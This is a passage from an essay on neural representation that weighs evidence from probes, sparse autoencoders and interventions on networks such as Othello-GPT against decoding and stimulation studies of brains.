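The control also changed a comparison between layers. Linear probes predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe does better on the first layer because words are easier to identify from it, so the higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer encodes part of speech better. Probes reached 96.3% accuracy on a similar network with untrained weights, so a score in the high nineties is not impressive by itself.

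*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe. Its prompt-based method reached 74.5% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The criticism seems right, because a vector that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up that word's random tag. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply that the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with the first layer and 65.2% with the second, so the control measures something about the layer as well as the probe.

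Control tasks remain a standard check, but each one excludes only the shortcut it was built to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when researchers transplant them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat that control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

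### Encoded but unused

A well-controlled probe can still read something that the network never uses. Suppose a tiny network receives x = 1 if a photograph shows a horse and z = 1 if it shows a field. Its hidden layer has two units:

h₁ = x + z, h₂ = x − z + 1

The network outputs "horse" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 2. A researcher trains a linear probe to detect fields, and the probe learns to output "field" if h₁ − h₂ is greater than 0.

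| Photograph | h₁, h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Probe | h₁ + h₂ | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a barn | 0, 1 | −1 | no field | 1 | not a horse |
| Cow in a field | 1, 0 | 1 | field | 1 | not a horse |
| Horse in a barn | 1, 2 | −1 | no field | 3 | horse |
| Horse in a field | 2, 1 | 1 | field | 3 | horse |

The probe is right every time. But the network depends only on the sum of the two units, which is 2x + 1 and doesn't involve z. We can erase the information about fields by replacing both units with their average, which gives (0.5, 0.5) for both cows and (1.5, 1.5) for both horses. The probe can then do no better than chance, but the network's sums and answers don't change. Both units matter to the network, and both vary with the presence of a field, so looking at the units separately would not have revealed that the network doesn't use the information about fields.

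Trained networks also encode information they don't need for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Another set of the same size had mixed tenses. A probe then read tense from one type of network with 82.8% accuracy after training on the past-tense set and 82.9% after training on the mixed set, where chance was 50%. Most of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random word vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

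In a more artificial test, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. It seems that a network with spare capacity may keep information simply because nothing in training removes it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which information the language model BERT uses by removing properties from its final layer and measuring how well it still predicted words. They repeatedly trained a linear probe and deleted the directions it used until no probe could beat the baseline. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

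Probes could identify a word's part of speech, using a coarse set of 12 tags, with 92.3% accuracy. Removing this information reduced BERT's word predictions from 94.1% correct to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after the random deletions. Probes could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information made almost no difference. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (0.085). These figures are for words that BERT could see in its input. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% after random deletions. Whether a model "uses" some information can therefore depend on the task.

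In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment and found that this method removed too much. With a finer set of 45 tags, it deleted so many directions that random deletions did more damage than targeted ones. They then tried two other, more precise methods, which delete only about one direction per tag. Removing the 12 coarse tags left word prediction at 86.9% or 90.2%, depending on the method, while random deletions left it at about 94%. BERT does appear to use part of speech, but the effect is a loss of roughly 4 to 7 points rather than 32.

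### Decoding from brain scans

Neuroscientists train similar classifiers on brain activity. In a typical study, participants look at striped patterns in two orientations while a scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each trial's activity is a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. The researcher trains a linear classifier on some of the trials and tests whether it can tell the orientations apart in the rest.

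Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that neuroscientists often rely on what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. The reasoning, as they reconstruct it, is that if one brain area represents orientation, other areas must be able to read it. A linear classifier is a plausible stand-in for those areas, because neurons also combine their inputs by something like a weighted sum. So if the classifier can read the information, the brain probably can too.

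Ritchie and his co-authors reply that a linear classifier can be biologically plausible and still "greedy": it will use any difference that separates the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, whose cells are known to encode orientation. These cells form columns too narrow for ordinary voxels to resolve, yet orientation is easy to decode from scans. The classifier may be using the uneven way that voxels sample the columns, large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. Decoding may therefore succeed for an unrelated reason even in an area that does represent what researchers decode.

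Higher decoding accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a brain area encodes a feature more strongly. In one study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from area MT, even though most cells in MT encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. A failure to decode a feature also doesn't show that the area doesn't encode it. In monkeys, researchers could not decode the identity of faces from scans of areas where recordings from single neurons show that identity is strongly encoded.

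Decoding can also mislead us about the form in which a system stores information. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary versions of numbers from their decimal features. The decoder succeeded because the two notations are systematically related, even though they are different codes.

Some of these problems are less serious for artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit separately. Elazar and colleagues even claim that if a probe performs at chance, the model can't be using the information. That is more plausible for a network than for a brain scan, but it holds only if the probe is flexible enough. For example, no linear probe can detect whether two units that are each 0 or 1 have the same value, although a later layer could easily compute this. It also remains a problem that linear classifiers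 use any information that helps separate the classes, as the probe for fields shows.

An obvious defence of the dictum is to connect decoding with behaviour. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects. Researchers could decode the shape category from the lateral occipital cortex, a higher visual area, only when people answered correctly. Earlier visual areas showed no such difference. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence that the higher area matters to the judgement, but they don't think it establishes what the area's activity represents, because activity in one area can correlate with information that another area uses.

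Some researchers think decoding results would be more informative when combined with a psychological model of how people use the information. For example, if people decide by comparing evidence with a boundary, they should respond faster to items that are further from it. Two studies found that distance from a classifier's boundary in brain activity predicted how quickly people responded. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because the model's prediction could have been wrong. However, a brain area that only mirrored the activity of the area used to make the decision would show the same relationship. *Canonical template tracking*, a later methods paper, still says that above-chance decoding reveals the content of brain representations.

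### Dictionaries of features

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead finds a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and researchers label them afterwards. Each direction is called a feature, meaning a vehicle inside the model rather than a property of the input.

The method assumes that a network encodes more properties than it has units, but that only a few of them apply to any one input. A small network first converts an activation vector x into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and then adds up the corresponding directions to reconstruct x:

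z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises large coefficients, which favours using few directions at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose that in a language model, text about a horse adds (1, 0) to the activations, and text about a Shetland pony adds a further (0, 1), giving (1, 1). With one direction for each contribution, the Shetland vector has coefficients of 1 and 1, which sum to 2. A third direction, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs the same vector with a single coefficient of 1.41. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients therefore favours a separate Shetland direction. The "horse" direction then stays inactive for Shetlands, although they are horses. This is an example of feature absorption,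 in which a feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive for some instances of it, which another feature represents instead.

To label a feature, researchers usually collect inputs that activate it strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Neuroscientists have long used a similar method, looking for the stimulus that makes a neuron fire most. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) points out that this leaves the content uncertain. V1 responds strongly to a natural scene on a computer screen, but this alone doesn't show whether V1 detects edges, scenes or images on screens. The fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other objects, but in car experts it also responds to cars, so some researchers think it deals with expertise rather than faces. Researchers can vary the possible causes separately or use a statistical model to estimate the contribution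 of each, but they can only test causes they have thought of.

For language models, researchers test a label by giving it to another language model, the judge, which predicts whether the feature will be active on texts that played no part in writing the label. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions:

score = (1/M) × (number of correct predictions on M texts)

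In *C2R* (2026), one model wrote each label from 15 samples and a second model, the judge, tested it on 15 new ones. The small number of samples is probably a bigger weakness than the use of a model as judge, since the judge agreed with people 97.3% of the time. If one horse text in a hundred is about a Shetland, even 15 test texts about horses would have only a 14% chance of including one. *DECODE* (2026) notes that testing one feature at a time fails to detect absorption, because each feature looks coherent in isolation.

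The scoring procedure also has problems. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices about the procedure, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports structural shortcuts in the evaluation data.

A more basic problem is that labels can score well even when the dictionary is partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they made partly random dictionaries by fixing some components at random values or keeping the directions close to random starting points. Labels for these dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The partly random dictionaries also worked about as well for editing the model's output.

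"Random" slightly overstates the comparison. In one version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to raise its cosine similarity with a perpendicular target from 0 to 0.6. The other versions restricted the directions or their activation patterns more severely, but still learned the remaining parts. Even so, the result shows that a good label isn't evidence that a direction is one of the model's own variables. The label may correctly predict which texts activate the direction even if the model uses different variables.

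Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all of them when every direction was equally common. The method can therefore work, but researchers can't tell from a good reconstruction whether it has.

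Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features in image models with concepts that people had marked in the images. They also made pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and checked whether the matching feature responded to the change. This is a stronger test than collecting the inputs that activate a feature most, because it separates attributes that normally occur together. Dictionaries of moderate size did best, and larger ones sometimes matched people's concepts less well.

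### What decoding supports on each view

A successful, well-controlled probe is enough to show that something is represented if representing it only means carrying information about it, which is the first of the levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish. The other views each require something different in addition.

On the teleosemantic view, for a state to represent something, the information it carries about that thing must have helped to explain why selection or training produced the state. Information about tense could not have helped the networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained only on past-tense sentences, so it didn't acquire a function from that training. It might have acquired one earlier, when the ready-made word vectors were learned. Heemskerk's version relies more directly on correlation, but even on that version the presence of a field would not be a candidate content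 in the tiny horse network, because it doesn't help to explain how the network recognises horses.

On the mechanistic view, a probe suggests where to look for a variable in the network's computation. The direction for fields is not such a variable, because the rest of the network does not use it. Even when a network uses a property, the probe may have found a different direction from the one later layers use.

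A probe that sorts inputs into two classes provides little evidence for the structural view. A probe that predicts a city's latitude from the network's activations for the city's name can provide evidence of a structural match, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that match.

Decoding has a clearer place in Egan's deflationary view, because her theory proper includes what a state varies with. But Egan also requires vehicles to help cause the capacity a researcher wants to explain, and the direction for fields causes nothing in the original network. If a company connected the probe to the network and used it to sort photographs by background, the direction would help cause the sorting. Egan could then accept that the direction represents fields in the larger system, even though nothing inside the original network had changed.

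## Evidence from interventions on artificial networks

The probe for fields in the tiny horse network was right every time, but the network did not use what the probe detected. Researchers test whether a network uses a state by changing that state and observing the output. They can do this more precisely in an artificial network than in a brain because they can set any activation to any value and rerun the network on the same input, which Yetman compares to having a time machine.

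### Removing, swapping and adding

In the tiny network, the sum of the two hidden units, h₁ + h₂, is 3 for horses and 1 for cows, whatever the background. The network answers "horse" if the sum is greater than 2. The table shows three ways of changing the sum without changing the difference h₁ − h₂, which carries the information about fields.

| Intervention | Photograph | h₁, h₂ before | h₁, h₂ after | Answer before | Answer after |
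|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation: set the sum to its average, 2 | Horse in a field | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | horse | not a horse |
| Swap: take the sum from a cow in a barn | Horse in a field | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | horse | not a horse |
| Addition: add 1 to both units | Cow in a field | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | not a horse | horse |

Ablation tests whether the network needs some information. When the sum is fixed at 2, for example, the network can't tell horses from cows, so it answers "not a horse" every time. But if ablation changes nothing, the network may still have been using the information. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at the same moment. Preventing only one of them would not have saved the house. Neural networks often have backups of this kind, so a researcher may need to remove several states together.

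Swapping activations between inputs tests the more specific claim that a particular value has the effect a hypothesis predicts. Here, substituting the cow's sum makes the network treat the horse as a cow. The units end up at (1, 0), as they normally do for a cow in a field, so the output step does not receive unusual values. Swapping both units completely would also have transferred the information about the background.

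Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. The method needs no second input, but it can easily push units outside their usual range. For example, adding 5 to each unit instead of 1 would give (6, 5), which no photograph produces.

Yetman discusses a 2024 experiment in which Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its original activation, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and described itself as the bridge. Raising a direction for brain science changed the model's choice of the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience. Yetman thinks these directions appear to qualify as representations. They can affect what the model writes, but a tenfold increase is weak evidence about what they do at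 their usual strength.

### Harding's tests

Harding turns the three criteria of information, use and misrepresentation into tests researchers could run. Harding divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which converts an input into an activation vector h, and a downstream part, which converts h into an output. Harding also assumes a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

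A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information about a property. Suppose half of the photographs show horses, so the entropy of the property is 1 bit. A probe's average cross-entropy on new photographs can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known. If the probe achieves 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a photograph shows a horse.

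The test for use is harder to define. We want to reduce the information about one property, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse. But even though we know every weight, we can't tell directly from the weights how the downstream part of the network reads a property such as the number of a noun. Harding uses probes to stand in for the ways it might do so. Not every probe is a plausible stand-in, so a researcher might allow only linear probes, for example, and only the smallest one that achieves a given accuracy.

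An intervention *a* reduces the information about a property if it makes every plausible, successful probe *g* for that property less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

A probe that gives "horse" a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that gives it 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. For every *other* property, the probes' predictions should stay roughly the same:

D_KL(g(h) ‖ g(a(h))) ≈ 0

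Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Harding calls this the control condition.

The control condition matters because an edit can damage information other than its target. When the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose we suspect that it uses information about which nouns are singular. We remove that information, and BERT now gives the two verbs equal probability, as we predicted. But if our edit also scrambled information about the sentence's structure, BERT might no longer be able to identify "man" as the subject. That alone could have produced the same result, so we would have no evidence that BERT had used the information about number.

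The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about number changes this to 50% each, the result supports the hypothesis. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it may be doing worse at the task, but it still strongly favors the singular verb. If the edit also damages the output on inputs for which the property doesn't matter, it has probably disturbed something else.

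The test for misrepresentation changes what the probes predict instead of making them uncertain. Suppose BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and we suspect that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. We edit the activations to move the probes' predictions towards a chosen set of probabilities *q*, again leaving other properties alone:

D_KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h))

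If *q* gives "noun" a probability of 1, and a probe's probability for "noun" rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the divergence falls from 1.61 to 0.36. Because "noun" is the true label, Harding calls this a correct intervention. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this is evidence that the original activation misrepresented the word.

We could also intervene to give a word a false label. Suppose we pushed the activations for a noun towards "verb", and later layers then processed the word as they process verbs. The activations would misrepresent the word, and we could measure the effect of that error on the rest of the computation.

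### What real edits leave out

Harding presents these tests as ideals that experiments can only approximate. Nobody can train probes for every other property, so a researcher has to choose the properties that might offer a rival explanation. It also helps to compare the edit with random edits of the same size, since almost any change to a vector will have some disruptive effect.

Swapping activations, one of the usual methods, requires two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, and such pairs are rare outside simple tasks. It also assumes that the network represented the second input correctly. A swap shows what the network would have done in the state it had for another sentence, which may differ from what it would have done if it had represented this one correctly.

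Elazar and colleagues repeatedly deleted the directions that a linear probe uses, but several properties may share those directions. Deleting the part of speech of "waltzes" could also damage the information about "danced". The deletion may also leave behind information that could be extracted non-linearly. Another method adjusts the activations in small steps until a probe produces the desired output. Harding suggests adding a penalty at each step for changing the predictions of other probes, which builds the control condition into the procedure.

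Interventions can't separate some properties, even in principle. If a network has a single direction that is active for horses and for cows at night, nobody can change what it indicates about "horse" without changing what it indicates about "horse or cow at night". Harding accepts that when two properties can't be controlled separately, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

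### Errors that a researcher causes

Philosophers want a representation to be capable of error by the system's own standards. They have not been strict about where errors come from, so an error imposed by a researcher may qualify, though this isn't obvious. In their own examples, Dretske's bacteria swim to their deaths because somebody holds a magnet near them, and a frog snaps at a pellet because an experimenter flicks it past. Philosophers dispute whether these are errors because they dispute what the states represent, not because an experimenter is involved.

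Unlike the bar magnet, an edit inside a network bypasses the process that normally produces the state. Neander's theory allows for error when a detector is damaged, and an edit is much like temporary damage, so on that theory the edit might be a clearer case of error than the magnet.

The more serious difficulty is that the researcher supplies both the true labels and the measure of success in Harding's test. For the photograph of the cow at night, if the labels are "horse" and "not a horse", lowering the activation along the horse direction improves the output, so the original activation was an error. If the labels are "horse or cow at night" and "neither", the same edit makes the output worse, so there was no error to correct. Harding stipulates the task so that the tests don't depend on solving the grounding problem, and says that the resulting notion of representation is relative to a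 task. The test can therefore show that a state is wrong relative to a task, but we need another theory to determine which task, if any, belongs to the system itself.

Within a given task, correcting an error the network made on its own seems to be better evidence than creating a new one. Inserting a false state that causes errors in later layers shows only that the state could cause a failure, whereas correcting a state to repair an actual failure, without changing other properties, also helps explain why the network failed.

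Yetman leaves out the misrepresentation criterion. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who uses only the highways, and someone who holds the compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost even with an accurate map. Yetman concludes that success can't be explained by accuracy alone, or failure by inaccuracy alone. That is true, but Yetman describes the first map as mostly inaccurate, and so assumes that a map can be wrong about the city even when its errors cause no failure. The argument shows that error and failure can each occur without the other. This is a reason to be careful with Harding's test, but not obviously a reason to give up the idea that representations can be wrong.

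### Othello-GPT

The most thoroughly studied case is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from the one where it is played.

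In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of GPT to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with 512 units each and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its training data did not include the rules or the state of the board. The researchers trained one version on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the second version's top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

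There are far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them all. As a further check, Li and colleagues trained another version after removing every game that opened with one particular move out of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games. This version had an error rate of 0.02% on games that were not in its training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, which wasn't much better than the 27% or so for probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, but they still got more than 25% of squares wrong on the untrained network. The trained network seemed to encode the board, but in a non-linear form.

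To find out whether the network used this code, Li and colleagues edited one square at a time. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported, say, a black disc in place of a white one:

x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

This resembles the rule for training a network, except that it changes the activations x instead of the weights. L measures how far the board decoded by the probe is from the desired board, and α sets the step size. The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit had already restored the original disc, because later layers can still use the unedited record of earlier moves. This looks a little like the self-correction in Buckner's theory of content, but the network doesn't learn from it.

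The edited network should now choose moves that are legal on the false board. If the false board allowed eight moves, for example, Li and colleagues took the network's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network scored against the same boards. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at least 94% of the edits must have produced no errors.

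Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially hard to explain by memorisation, because the network could not have remembered a game that led to such a board. The result also gives some assurance about the control condition. Whether a move is legal depends on several squares, so if the edit had scrambled the network's encoding of neighbouring squares, the predicted moves would usually have been wrong. The result is weaker evidence that the edit preserved other information, such as whatever the network encodes about the order of past moves.

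Editing each square in turn also showed which squares mattered to a given move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned to imitate players trying to win.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear code in the same network. They changed only the labels, classifying each disc as "mine" or "yours" (belonging to the current player or the opponent) instead of black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75% for the earlier linear probes for colour.

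To see how this can happen, let *a* be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white.

| Disc | Current player | a | t | a × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A linear probe can read "mine" directly from *a*. Reading the colour requires the product of *a* and *t*, which a linear probe can't compute because it only takes a weighted sum of the two, but a probe with a hidden layer can. So the earlier probes had probably read the board correctly, but computed part of the translation into black and white themselves.

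Nanda and colleagues then changed squares by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at every layer. Flipping a disc this way produced an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method's 0.12, although the new method needed only one addition per layer. Removing a disc produced an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

They took the result as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". People watching a game see black and white discs, but the rules of Othello are the same for both players. By describing the board as "mine" and "yours" rather than by colour, a network can use one rule for legal moves instead of a separate version for each player.

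The edits alone wouldn't have revealed this, because in any one position, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. An edit that works under one description therefore also works under the other. The difference appears only across positions, because a single "mine" direction works on both players' turns, whereas a direction for "black" would have to reverse whenever the turn changed. So researchers who attribute a content based on an intervention should ask whether the same edit, under the same description, works wherever that description applies.

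On the mechanistic view, "mine" is the content of the state because it names the variable that the later steps use, even though the activations also carry information about colour. Egan could say that both descriptions are available as glosses and that one of them makes the computation much easier to follow. The experiments can't decide between these views, but they rule out saying, on either view, that a linear direction in this network stands for "black".

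Sometimes it is less clear which description is natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the force of gravity between two objects and contains a unit whose value is the square of the distance between them. We could call this unit a non-linear code for distance, but we could equally call it a linear code for the quantity the calculation needs, because Newton's law uses the square of the distance.

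They also found a linear code for whether the latest move had flipped a given disc, which they had no obvious reason to expect. When they subtracted the direction for a flip, the average number of errors, scored against a board without that flip, fell from 1.686 to 0.486. This edit is less effective than the others but clearly affects the moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since studied the game with new probing methods and several language models, which broadens the evidence from decoding.

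Othello-GPT's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end, when most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may also use simpler rules, such as combining "empty" with whether the neighbouring discs are "mine". Yet editing the represented board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The network seems able to use the board late in the game without always needing it. "It chose this move because it represented the board" may therefore fully explain a move in the middle of the game but only partly explain one near the end.

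### Edits that work through an unused pathway

An edit can change a network's behaviour exactly as predicted and still be misleading about how the network normally works, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023. The following toy network, which isn't theirs, shows the mechanism they had in mind.

The network has three units. Unit *u* is 1 for a horse and 0 for a cow. Unit *c* has the same values, but the output doesn't depend on it. Unit *d* is 0 for every photograph. The network answers "horse" if u + 2d is greater than 0.5, so changing *d* could change the answer. Suppose a researcher searches for a direction that controls the answer and finds the one halfway between *c* and *d*. The position along it is w = (c + d)/√2.

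| | u | c | d | w | u + 2d | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | horse |
| Cow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not a horse |
| Cow, with w from the horse | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | horse |
| Horse, with w from the cow | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | not a horse |

Without intervention, the network relies entirely on *u*, even though a probe can read "horse" perfectly from the direction and swapping the direction's value between photographs reverses the answer every time. The direction correlates with horses because of *c*, which doesn't affect the answer, and it can change the answer because of *d*, which never normally varies. The swap carries information from *c* to *d*, creating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

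Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported that this happens in real language models, both when the models identify the person a sentence refers to and when they recall facts. They proposed separating a direction into the part that affects the next step and the part that doesn't, then testing the first part alone. In the toy network, the first part is *d*, which is 0 for both a horse and a cow, so swapping it between them changes nothing and the apparent control disappears. They didn't reject this kind of intervention altogether, and gave an example in which it found a direction that earlier work on the model had led them to expect.

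In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They argued that the test would therefore reject explanations that Makelov, Lange and Nanda themselves would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in real models to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

The two sides can agree about what happens in the toy network. The direction *w* works for controlling it. But in any ordinary run, it is false that the network answered "horse" because *w* was high, since setting *c* to zero would lower *w* without changing the answer. Representational explanations are usually about ordinary runs, so the worry seems right for them, even if the proposed definition is too broad. The toy network also shows why Harding's use test can't rely on behaviour alone. The swap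 pushes *d* to values it never otherwise takes, which a probe for unusual activations would detect.

There is some evidence that the edits to Othello-GPT use the network's normal pathway. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights of the first layer, where attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a sequence, record which squares players have already used. For each square, they compared the direction in which the heads write this record with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite, so the network itself writes along roughly the same line as the researchers' edits. This evidence covers only "empty", and the case for "mine" and "yours" rests more on how precisely the edits worked, since an unused pathway would be unlikely to produce the right legal moves for so many different boards.

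### Representation or memorisation

Yetman uses these experiments to argue that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models. The rival view is that a model picks its outputs, with some randomness, from a look-up table, which is a long list of inputs paired with outputs. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 is a look-up table, and it doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. If language models were look-up tables, they too should fail on inputs unlike those in their training data.

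Yetman sets four conditions for representation. A state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to use this information, using it must enable the system to behave robustly with respect to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust in Yetman's sense if it would survive small changes in the circumstances. Probes can test the first two conditions and interventions the other two, and Othello-GPT does well on all four.

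The other main example is a 2022 study of colour by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from elsewhere. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% on these pairings, which it couldn't have memorised.

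Yetman doesn't think success on new inputs is enough to establish representation. Suppose Maha drives from work to collect her children from school, a trip she has never made from there before. She may have used a map, but she could also have tried every road, or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. To find out which, we would have to look inside the car or her head. This is why Othello-GPT, whose internal states researchers edited, is much better evidence than the colour study, which involved no such edits.

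One might object that a model could store patterns loosely instead of exactly. A translation program that had never seen "kitty" might group it with "kitten" because they share pairs of letters, and so translate it as *chaton*. Yetman replies that the groups themselves represent features of the input, so this is a version of the representational view. But if grouping inputs by shared letters is enough for representation, the only remaining rival is a literal list of stored answers, which may not be what most people who call language models memorisers meant. The reply also moves the view closer to the lax standard that Ramsey complained about, on which almost anything that responds reliably to something represents it.

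Yetman, however, concludes only that representations explain some of what language models do, and allows that plain memorisation explains some of the rest. This seems well supported for Othello-GPT. It is less secure for models trained on ordinary language, because random games of Othello suit this kind of learning unusually well. Every legal move depends on the board, the earlier moves fully determine the board, and researchers know in advance what a complete representation would contain.

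The experiments also suggest that knowing what a network represents, and not only what causes its behavior, lets people predict that behavior without running the network. The weights determine what Othello-GPT will do after any edit, but someone who had only the weights would have to run the network to find out. Someone who knows that the network encodes the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" can take a board that has never occurred in any game, work out the legal moves by hand, and predict the network's choices before running it.

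## Evidence from experiments on brains

Neuroscientists can make selected cells in an animal's brain fire and observe what the animal does. These experiments can show that the animal uses a piece of information, whereas decoding brain activity shows only that the information is present. Researchers could also edit Othello-GPT's record of a single square and rerun the network on the same game, but nobody can do this with a brain.

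### Stimulating area MT

Almost all cells in area MT of the visual cortex respond to movement, and each fires most for one direction, called its preferred direction. Cells with similar preferred directions sit together in columns (Thomson and Piccinini 2018, *Neural Representations Observed*). An electrode in one column can therefore excite many cells that respond to the same direction.

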